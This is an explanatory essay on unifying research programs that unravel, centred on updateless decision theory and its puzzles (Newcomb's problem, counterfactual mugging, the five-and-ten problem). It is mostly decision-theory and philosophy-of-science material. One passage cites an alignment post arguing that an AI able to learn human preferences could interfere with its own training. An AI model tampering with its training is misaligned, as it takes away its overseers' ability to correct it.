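# Research programs that seemed to solve many problems at once and then unraveled

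## What does it mean for a unifying research program to unravel?

A unifying research program is one in which several people spend years extending a central idea to problems that others had treated separately. Some of these programs win support quickly because the idea appears to solve many problems at once, then run into difficulties that nobody can cleanly fix. Wei Dai described one such case in a discussion on his shortform page at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai originated updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice in which an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Dai recalled that people on the forum were excited at first because UDT and a close relative, functional decision theory (FDT), seemed to solve a lot of open problems "in one swoop", but that fairly soon,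 and for years afterwards, they kept noticing more problems with no clear fix.

A unifying research program unravels when it loses its early promise of a general solution. This can happen without the program being wrong. UDT has no accepted disproof, and in the same discussion Dai still called it a relatively promising direction to explore, though not a good decision theory as it stands.

### The vocabulary

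A *research program* is a line of work in which several people try for years to extend one central idea to new problems. An example would be a group of bakers who spend a decade trying to trace every bad loaf to the temperature of the dough. The central idea is a *unifying framework* when its supporters offer it as the common answer to problems that people used to treat separately. The bakers' framework is the claim that sour, flat and dense loaves, which others blame on the yeast, the flour and the kneading, all come from dough at the wrong temperature.

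A *counterexample* is a specific case in which the framework gives a wrong answer or none, such as a dense loaf from dough that sat at the right temperature all night. A *patch* is a change meant to save the framework from a counterexample; the bakers might say that the framework doesn't cover rye. A *baseline* is the simplest existing method for a task, against which people judge a new method, and here it is the recipe on the back of the flour bag. A *proxy metric* is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about, as when the bakers judge bread by the height of the loaf because measuring is quicker than tasting.

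Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics, popularized the term "research programme". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he divided a program into a "hard core" of central theses, which its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Astronomers, for example, cannot predict tonight's sky from Newton's laws alone. They also have to assume where the planets are and how heavy they are, and if a planet strays from its predicted path, they look for an unknown body pulling on it before they question the laws. Lakatos thought that every theory is "born refuted", in that it faces unexplained cases from the start. On this view, a program may be healthy even if it has many counterexamples and patches.

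Patches still have drawbacks, which are easiest to see in mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos wrote a long classroom dialogue, *Proofs and Refutations*, about what happened to this conjecture. One counterexample in it is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, which doubles every count, giving 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another is a square picture frame with joints across its corners, where 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

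The obvious fix is to restrict the claim to solids without holes or tunnels. This handles both cases, but it also excludes a solid that obeys the formula. A cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, leaving a ring-shaped face at each end, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. (This is the picture frame without the joints.) If the defenders keep restricting the claim whenever someone finds an exception, they end up with the irrefutable but useless claim that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2.

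### Five ways to unravel

A program can unravel in several ways. Someone may disprove it or find a contradiction in it. Cases that it cannot handle may pile up. Its researchers may turn out to have only moved the hard part into an undefined term. A simpler method may beat it, or the circumstances that made the work worthwhile may change. These overlap, and a single program may go through more than one.

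Disproof is the cleanest way for a program to unravel and, outside mathematics, probably the least common. If the central idea is a precise universal claim, like Euler's, one counterexample refutes it as stated. Most frameworks are looser. A failed prediction shows that the core and the auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true together, but logic doesn't determine which of them to drop. Copernicus put the Earth in motion around the Sun in 1543, which implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers didn't detect this shift until 1838 because earlier telescopes were too weak. By then they had long since accepted, correctly, that the Earth moves. A program may even survive an outright contradiction. Lakatos held that Niels Bohr was right to press on with a model of the atom whose basic assumptions were inconsistent with one another.

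More often the trouble comes piecemeal. *patch resistant*, a LessWrong article about the difficulties of controlling advanced AI, uses its title for problems where most simple fixes recreate the difficulty somewhere else. Its historical example is a burglar alarm. If the alarm goes off, there is probably a burglar, unless you learn that there was an earthquake, which can also set off alarms. In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so AI researchers who represented everything in logic devised "nonmonotonic" logics, in which it can. According to the article, these logics accumulated endless special cases because the researchers had no compact way to represent causes. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, now handles the alarm without special rules.

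That is a critic's account, and logicians still develop nonmonotonic systems and find uses for them. But it illustrates how a program can unravel without a decisive failure. Each patch works on the case that prompted it, so the evidence against the framework is how often its defenders need another patch.

A framework that relies on an undefined term was never finished. Suppose a theory of baking tells people to use the right temperature, but defines that as whatever temperature produces good bread. The theory fits every loaf, and a beginner can do nothing with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who developed functional decision theory (FDT) with Nate Soares, advised in *Passing the Recursive Buck* (2008) that when an explanation rests on a black box, you should look inside, and if you find another black box, you probably have a problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has raised a similar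 difficulty for FDT. Applying the theory requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function had yielded a different output from the one it actually yields. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate that, though to their credit they flagged it as the main open question. Every young theory contains placeholders, and a placeholder is a serious problem only if it turns out to contain most of what made the original problem hard.

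A program can also be right and still lose to a simpler method. The bakers' thermometers and charts may really improve their bread, while a customer with the flour-bag recipe does just as well in half the time. People who only compare this year's score on a proxy metric with last year's can report steady progress for a long time without learning that the baseline was ahead throughout. The burglar alarm is arguably another example, since a more compact tool did the job that the special cases were for.

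Changes in the outside world can also end a research program. If the bakery buys a cabinet that keeps all dough at one temperature, a theory of how temperature affects bread is as true as before, but nobody there needs it. In *Historical Inductions*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi makes the related point that researchers have abandoned successful scientific theories for reasons other than thinking them false. Such cases differ from plain interference. Lakatos's example was Mendelian genetics, which disappeared from Soviet Russia in the 1950s because Trofim Lysenko, a favorite of Stalin's, persecuted the people who practiced it, even though the scientific case for it was as good as ever.

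### What can happen afterwards

Once a program has unraveled, researchers may abandon it, narrow it, repair it or, after an interval, revive it.

Narrowing means keeping the idea only for the cases where it works, as with Euler's formula for solids without holes. Repair means changing the idea so that it achieves its original aim. Mathematicians repaired Euler's formula this way. For a solid with a single unbroken surface, g tunnels and no ring-shaped faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the picture frame. The hollow cube has an outer and an inner surface, and each contributes 2. A fair test of a repair is whether the old counterexamples become instances of the new rule, as they do here.

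Parts of a research program can survive after the rest is abandoned. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how strongly light reflects where two materials meet, on the theory that light is a vibration in an ether that fills all space. Physicists gave up the ether, but the equations reappeared unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, with a different account of what they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had this example in mind when he told a congress of physicists in 1900 that "ruins can still be good for something".

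Revival is harder to illustrate, and the closest example may be atomism, which had only fallen out of favor with part of the profession. Many scientists of the late nineteenth century regarded atoms as a useful fiction at best. In the first decade of the twentieth, Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, as the effect of atoms, and the leading sceptics changed their minds one after another. A historian judging the program in 1890 would have reached the opposite verdict from one judging it in 1913, so any such verdict needs a date. Lakatos accepted that a program's health varies over time. He regarded it as a matter of degree and often insisted that a declining program can recover.

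Proponents frequently deny that their program has unraveled. In an earlier post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed seven open problems, said that most of them were wide open, and doubted whether UDT was even on the right track. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, disagreed in the comments. Kosoy granted that the problems were open and that none of the old formal versions of UDT was correct, but argued that later progress had reinforced the intuition behind UDT and its recommendations in many specific scenarios. In Lakatos's terms, Kosoy defended the hard core at the expense of the belt. Dai was not persuaded, because in his experience of philosophical questions an approach can seem close to a final solution and then "a bunch of new problems pop up".

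The two agreed on nearly all the facts but differed over how much to expect from unfinished work, and no counterexample could have settled that disagreement. In the shortform discussion, a participant who knew the academic literature better than Dai did raised a different possibility, that Dai might be wrong about what the open problems were. If so, UDT had achieved less early on than its admirers supposed.

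### Why hand-picked cases cannot give a failure rate

We can't tell how often unifying programs unravel by looking only at ones that did. Ten such cases could come from a population of twelve programs or of twelve hundred.

Philosophers of science have argued over this mistake for decades. In 1981 Larry Laudan published a list of twelve successful theories that scientists later rejected, including phlogiston and the ether, and in 2013 Peter Vickers offered an improved list of twenty. Critics of science's claim to truth use such lists to argue that today's successful theories are probably false as well. Mizrahi replies that neither list is a random sample, because successful theories did not all have the same chance of being included. Similarly, naming a few smokers who never fell ill does not disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer. This objection seems decisive against using the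 lists to estimate how often successful theories turn out to be false. Hand-picked cases can still refute a claim that something never happens and show in detail how it happened once.

Optimists can also pick cases that suit their argument. In 1895 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt, arguing that it had broken its promises. The physiologist Charles Richet answered with a list of successes and a story about two researchers who wrote in 1823 that chemists would almost certainly never isolate the coloring matter of blood. Forty years later chemists had isolated it and were studying it as haemoglobin. Richet's story shows that a declaration of hopelessness can be wrong, but not how many such declarations were right.

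The missing quantity is the base rate, the proportion of all programs, including forgotten ones, that turn out well or badly. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender take up the charge that the best-known arguments on both sides of the dispute about scientific truth neglect the base rate, and they use this charge to explain why the dispute seems impossible to resolve.

A subtler version of the error concerns causes. The LessWrong post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* suggests that the large "graveyard" of failed proposals for making advanced AI systems share human preferences points to a common cause. (The "hard core" of its title is that shared obstacle, not Lakatos's set of protected theses.) In support of its candidate, the post also argues directly that a machine competent enough to learn what people want is already competent enough to interfere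 with its own training. That argument may well be right, but the number of failed proposals adds little to it, because there could be just as many if each had failed for a different reason. To tell whether the failures share the supposed cause, one would have to check whether it was absent from proposals that worked.

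## Why did updateless decision theory seem to solve so many problems?

The people who took up UDT already knew of several puzzles in which following the standard theories of rational choice seems to lead to bad decisions. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. You are offered an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is nearly always right has already guessed your choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the guess was that you would leave the open one.

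### Two standard theories and a complaint against each

The two main theories both tell you to maximize expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both with one formula:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

Here a is an act, each w is a way the world might be, u(w) is the value of w, and cr(w : a) is your degree of belief in w given a. The theories interpret "given" differently. In *evidential decision theory* (EDT) it means conditional probability, or how likely w is if you learn that you do a. In *causal decision theory* (CDT) it means, roughly, how likely w would be as a result of your doing a. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes CDT as choosing acts that causally promote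 good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they don't cause.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. EDT values taking only the closed box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist replies that the closed box either already contains the million or doesn't. If p is your probability that it does, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so causal decision theory recommends taking both, whatever p is.

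The usual complaint against CDT is that its followers leave with $1,000 while evidential decision theorists leave with a million. The standard reply is that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. Meacham grants that this reply is consistent but doesn't find it satisfying. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz sides with causal theorists. He traces the disagreement to whether we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behavior by how well it pays.

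CDT also faces counterexamples from Andy Egan (2007), which Wedgwood calls compelling in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. In one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Given his present beliefs, CDT recommends pressing it, even though by doing so he would learn that he is probably about to die.

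If EDT fails, it fails in the opposite direction from CDT. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a common genetic cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, quotes Brian Skyrms's 1980 judgment that if Fisher were right and smoking were pleasant and otherwise harmless, you would be foolish to give it up, because you either have the gene or you don't. But giving it up would be evidence that you lack the gene, so EDT, as philosophers usually read it, favors giving it up. A theory that favors both taking one box and smoking would avoid the standard objections to CDT and EDT.

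### How UDT chooses

Wei Dai set out such a theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had a "timeless decision theory", a forerunner of FDT, but seemed unlikely to publish it soon. Dai therefore combined ideas from the forum with a few new ones, aiming for a theory that was "hopefully not so paradox-prone".

Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a decision, Y. If S returns Y, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and run accordingly. Other programs may never call S but use different code, S′, that always gives the same answers, so their behavior depends on Y too. Dai calls these effects logical consequences, and they matter because a good predictor may be running something like S′.

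The physical universe, on this view, is a program that contains S as a subroutine. Nobody knows which program it is, so the designer gives S a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might run. If what you want to happen in one candidate world doesn't depend on what happens in another, this amounts to a prior probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. For every possible output, S then estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output, and it returns the one with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts this as a formula:

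EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a complete record of how all the programs run, and M is the probability of that record if S were to return Y on input X. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but didn't explain how it works. *Towards a New Decision Theory* acknowledges that how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. How to translate human preferences into U was also an open problem.

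The theory is updateless because S never revises the probabilities of the world-programs in light of X. An agent that sees a coin land tails still considers the worlds in which it landed heads. Those worlds affect its choice if S's output makes a difference in them. Otherwise, they add the same amount to every option and don't change the comparison.

Dai included an example to show that such an agent can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws them one by one, the agent has to state the probability that the next is red, and it scores best on average if its stated probabilities are accurate. The best rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. The agent finds them by choosing the rule that does best over all the possible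 orders, and that rule takes account of the draws so far.

Six months later Dai found a bug. Suppose someone copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. If the two choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. Under the original theory, now called UDT1, copy 1 asks what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options pay nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options pay $10 and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

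Dai's fix, UDT1.1, has S choose a whole map from inputs to outputs before it looks at its own input. Two of the four maps here (1 to A and 2 to B, or the reverse) pay $10 to each copy. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, and each then looks up its own number in the chosen map. In McAllister's notation, the agent chooses a map f once, to maximize EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E). The fix is clean, but carrying it out literally can take a lot of computation, since an agent with two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs has over a million maps to compare.

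The discussion of the bug also showed how much UDT1's results depended on M, the agent's mathematical intuition. One commenter pointed out that a UDT1 agent would do fine if M happened to contain the right probabilities. Another called this cheating, because the first had picked the intuition to produce the answer everyone already wanted.

### Three problems, one method

To apply UDT to a puzzle, you write the situation as a program that calls S, the agent's decision procedure, wherever something depends on what the agent would do, including inside a predictor. Then you list the possible policies, calculate the expected utility of each under the prior, and follow the best one.

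In Newcomb's problem, the program calls S when the predictor guesses and again when you choose. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they follow from one computation determining both the guess and the choice.

The Prisoner's Dilemma works similarly if the other player is an exact copy of you. Suppose that by cooperating you send $3 to the other player, and by defecting you put $1 in your own pocket. Whatever the other player does, you are $1 better off if you defect, so a causal decision theorist defects. But if your copy has received the same input as you, the program calls S twice with that input and gets the same answer both times. You either both cooperate and get $3 each or both defect and get $1 each, so a UDT agent cooperates.

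We can conclude little from this about opponents who aren't copies. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs then play one Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect in such a game themselves, it seems they should program their AIs to defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. The commenter disliked exceptions and admitted being confused.

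*Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which Vladimir Nesov published a few months before Dai's post, describes a case in which UDT differs from both older theories. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had no warning, so you could not commit beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

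Paying now gains you nothing. But judged from the prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse when Omega asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A UDT agent pays because its choice affects the heads world, which it never removed from the calculation.

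Commenters tried to make this easier and harder to accept. One imagined a raffle with two tickets left, either of which might win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you with $100 of his money. The ticket loses, and Bob wants to be repaid. Most people feel that they owe him the money, although another reader objected that continuing to live next to Bob gives you a separate reason to pay.

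A better objection adds "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Defenders answered that Nesov's puzzle stipulates Omega, not No-mega. That is fair, but an agent that never updates has to take its probabilities from its prior, and the puzzle doesn't specify the agent's prior before Omega appeared.

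| | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Fisher's smoking gene | smoke | give it up | smoke |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

The last column is understandably attractive, though its smoking entry is the most debatable. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 introduction, a newcomer to the forum writing as AlephNeil reaches that entry by arguing that a gene which makes people smoke has in effect written part of their source code in advance. UDT assumes that the agent controls all of its code, so AlephNeil discards the correlation between gene and choice and treats the gene as pure chance. One reader praised the summary but thought this step "seems like cheating".

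A similar worry applies to Newcomb's problem. One could write the predictor so that it calls a separate procedure, S₁, identical to S. A causal decision theorist says that S₁'s output would not have changed if S had returned something else, and on that reading the same method favors taking both boxes. A commenter who raised this thought Dai's version of the program was right, but wanted to know why. Another answered that the program is only a translation of the problem as stated. I don't think that settles it, because the two sides disagree about which translation is faithful.

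Forum members later distinguished a simple version of UDT from a general one. In the simple version, you treat the whole problem as a one-player game and play the best strategy. In the general version, the agent gets a description of an entire universe and has to work out which parts of it depend on its decision. Most of the quick successes came from the simple version, where the puzzle's author has already identified those parts.

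### The list of ten problems

*List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, which Dai wrote in 2012, contains ten problems. Dai had been describing UDT as "a step towards solving" one or another of these problems, which is a weaker claim than having solved them. Counterfactual mugging isn't on the list. UDT's success varies considerably across the ten problems.

| Problem | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | answered | One computation fixes both the guess and the choice |
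| Prisoner's Dilemma | answered for copies | The theory gives no general rule for other opponents |
| Building an agent that cares about the world and not just its own sensory inputs | partly answered | U covers the whole world, but someone has to supply U |
| What decisions are, and which consequences count | restated | A decision is an output, and its consequences are whatever M implies |
| Sleeping Beauty | restated | A question about belief becomes one about bets |
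| How to decide if all possible worlds exist | restated | Probabilities become degrees of concern for each world |
| Quantum immortality | restated | It becomes a question of which futures you value |
| Uncertainty about who, where or when you are | removed by assumption | U has no place for "me" or "now" |
| Uncertainty about mathematics | removed by assumption | M supplies the probabilities |
| Whether the universe does things no computer can | removed by assumption | Dai takes it that the theory extends beyond programs |

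The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows what restating a problem can achieve. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

With UDT, Beauty needs a policy but not a probability. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of c dollars, the policy of buying is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c, so she should pay up to about 67 cents, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If only Monday's ticket counts, she should pay up to 50 cents. Both camps can agree with these calculations. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) concludes that "you can act as if there were no fact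 of the matter" about which day it is. Someone who wanted to know what Beauty should believe will feel that this doesn't answer the question. AlephNeil thought that the question still had an answer once her policy was fixed, and argued for 1/3.

A commenter on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* challenged the entry on quantum immortality, the idea that if every quantum outcome happens in some branch of reality, you will always find yourself in a branch where you survive. The commenter objected that the difficulty is deciding how much you care about the various branches, and that once you have decided, CDT and EDT lead to the same choices as UDT. Dai replied from personal experience. Before UDT, Dai had toyed with the idea that a decision selects the branch into which your consciousness continues, and the new theory had made it clearer what a decision is. That clarification was useful,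 but it did not solve the problem.

The assumption about "me" is the easiest to overlook. U ranks whole histories of the world, so a UDT agent can't prefer $100 for itself over $100 for an identical copy elsewhere unless that preference can be stated in impersonal terms. Most people seem to have such self-regarding preferences. Dai later acknowledged that he had assumed them away without entirely meaning to, and said it was unclear how to drop the assumption while keeping the theory's attractions.

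### How much people claimed, and how much was new

The strongest claims came soon after the first post. In a discussion with the economist Robin Hanson, Dai wrote that UDT seemed to handle every case of time inconsistency with a single agent, where you want to bind yourself to a choice that you will later want to change. Games with several players remained open. Hanson found this odd, since the time inconsistencies that game theorists study all involve several players. Yudkowsky replied that timeless and updateless decision theory together had already solved all the ordinary time inconsistencies in conventional game theory. Yet in the same discussion he reported a possible problem with UDT, and he had not fully adopted it.

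AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* made the theory look even simpler by reducing it to the instruction to choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. In one of its examples, you are a hitchhiker stranded in a desert, and a driver who can read people will take you to town only if you will pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 10 and paying costs 1. Once in town, you would get 10 by keeping the money and 9 by paying. But the policy of paying is better, because the driver would leave you behind if your policy were to refuse, and you would get 0. A commenter urged AlephNeil to publish in a philosophy or game theory journal if nobody else had already done so. Others were less enthusiastic. In November 2010 cousin_it, who had just written an admiring explanation of UDT, was still "on the fence" about accepting it and could list five open problems from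 memory.

Philosophers had developed parts of the idea earlier. Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice* in 1990, arguing that a rational agent can adopt a plan and later carry it out because it was the plan, even when a fresh calculation would favor something else. David Gauthier made a similar argument. According to Bermúdez (2010), the standing difficulty is that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. The person whom Omega asks for $100 faces much the same difficulty.

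The closest precursor is Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, in which the agent follows the strategy that looks best given its initial beliefs. *Binding and Its Consequences* sketches the theory and discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is a small gain, and she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10, only if she accepts infinitely many. One more piece never determines whether she is expelled, so she takes them all. She gains 1 from the whole apple and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. She would have done better with a plan to stop somewhere. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself, not in the decision theory, but Meacham disagreed. An early draft of the paper is dated 20 May 2009, almost three months before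 Dai's post.

Others also came close to UDT. *Timeline of decision theory* records that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a procedure of Joshua Von Korff's that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking case. Von Korff had also come up with a version of counterfactual mugging. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box after all. His argument came too late to count as a precursor, but it suggests that academics could reach some of UDT's verdicts independently.

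Years later, in the shortform discussion described at the start, Dai agreed that Meacham's theory amounts to an updateless version of CDT or EDT. It lacks the other half of UDT, the idea that you are choosing the output of a computation wherever that computation runs. Dai had joined the two halves in one explicit proposal, which apparently nobody in academic philosophy had done before. But only the first half, choosing a policy from the prior, had a precise academic counterpart. The second half depended on M, which Dai had left for later.

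## What went wrong with updateless decision theory?

Even a toy UDT agent needs M, the probabilities of what would follow from each possible output. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried to supply M through mathematical proof. An agent that knows its own source code and the program of its world can look for proofs of sentences such as "if I return this output, the utility is 10" and act on them. This agent doesn't have to guess M, but it can get a very simple choice wrong.

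### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose you may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. Let A be the amount you take and U your utility, which equals A. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum discussion, concerns an agent that searches for a proof of the following sentence and takes the $5 if it finds one:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The second half is true if the agent takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would give U = 10. The arrow is the "if" of formal logic, where "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. When the agent takes the $5, "A = 10" is false, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true, as is "if A = 10, then Y" for any other Y.

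If the whole sentence, P, has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes both halves of P true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can work this out from its own code. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

To see why, take a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from those two facts it can prove P. By assumption, if P is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, P is true. That is what L means, so this argument is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and P follows. The agent finds this proof of P and takes the $5.

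One participant in the discussion fairly objected that the programmer had rigged this agent to look for an odd sentence, and that it could never take the $10 anyway. But an agent that looks for any pair of payoffs and acts on the first proof it finds can make the same mistake if it finds the harmful proof first.

Two patches work when the agent can prove what its options pay. One is to search for proofs of the highest payoff first. If the agent proved that taking the $5 pays $10, it would take the $5 and receive only $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms rule that out. The other patch is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any option it proves it won't take. If its axioms are sound, it can therefore never prove in advance that it will refuse a particular option.

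In most decisions nobody can prove the payoffs, so the agent needs probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. The five-and-ten problem comes back here. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the market's prices, so it takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet next time.

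The natural remedy is to have the agent occasionally try each option at random. This teaches it to take the $10, but random choices could be disastrous for an agent that makes many high-stakes decisions. The remedy also fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent gets a large bonus if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't foresee the random choices either. When the agent randomly takes the $10, the prediction stays the same, so the agent earns $5 more than it would have by taking the $5. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent loses the bonus.

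### When more computing power makes an agent poorer

Gary Drescher noticed another problem. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it reasons in general terms about how such agents behave. The agent runs its simulation and learns what is in the closed box. Since it regards the contents as settled, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty.

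*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves a result of this kind for agents that search for proofs from the highest payoff down. In one case, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and can search without limit. The agent can read only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The agent proves that the predictor will correctly foresee its choice, takes one box, and gets $1,000,000.

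With the two swapped, the agent has unlimited time and the weaker axioms. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent can prove that taking both pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove this with a short proof, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A commenter pointed out that this agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be defensible, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing and doesn't prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

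The same weakness lets a human beat a superintelligent UDT agent in a game described in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that the UDT agent is very good at prediction, and writes 9. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing.

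A forum member suggested that the agent could decide not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev answered that the task was to find a general theory that solves the case automatically, and that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". A more principled patch is *logical updatelessness*. A UDT agent already ignores what it has observed when it chooses a policy, so perhaps it should also ignore what it has calculated.

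*Two Major Obstacles* contains an example in which an agent does better by choosing its policy from the beliefs it had before learning a fact. As a numerical illustration, suppose the agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and may take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100, provided a predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Always taking $10 is worth $10. Taking $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 is worth 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50 on average. If a coin determined the bit, ordinary UDT would find the better policy. But if the bit is the answer to a sum the agent has already done, the agent needs the beliefs it had before doing the sum, and a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to.

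An agent that ignored all its calculations would have a worse problem, because it couldn't work out what its choices imply, including what a predictor with similar code would do. So an updateless agent has to use some of its mathematical knowledge and ignore the rest, and nobody has found a general way to decide which knowledge to use.

### If the algorithm had returned something else

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a commenter blames the five-and-ten problem on using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in *counterfactuals*, such as "if I had taken the $10, I would have had $10". UDT and FDT need counterfactuals about mathematics, because an algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the algorithm returns "one box", the agent has to consider what would have happened if it had returned "both", which is as impossible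 as 2 + 2 being 5.

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call such suppositions *counterpossibles* and discuss two ways of formalizing them. One is proof search, and the other uses a diagram of what depends on what. You set the algorithm's output by hand and follow the arrows to see what changes. This method gives sensible answers if somebody has already drawn the arrows, but in a new situation the agent has to work out which other computations depend on its own.

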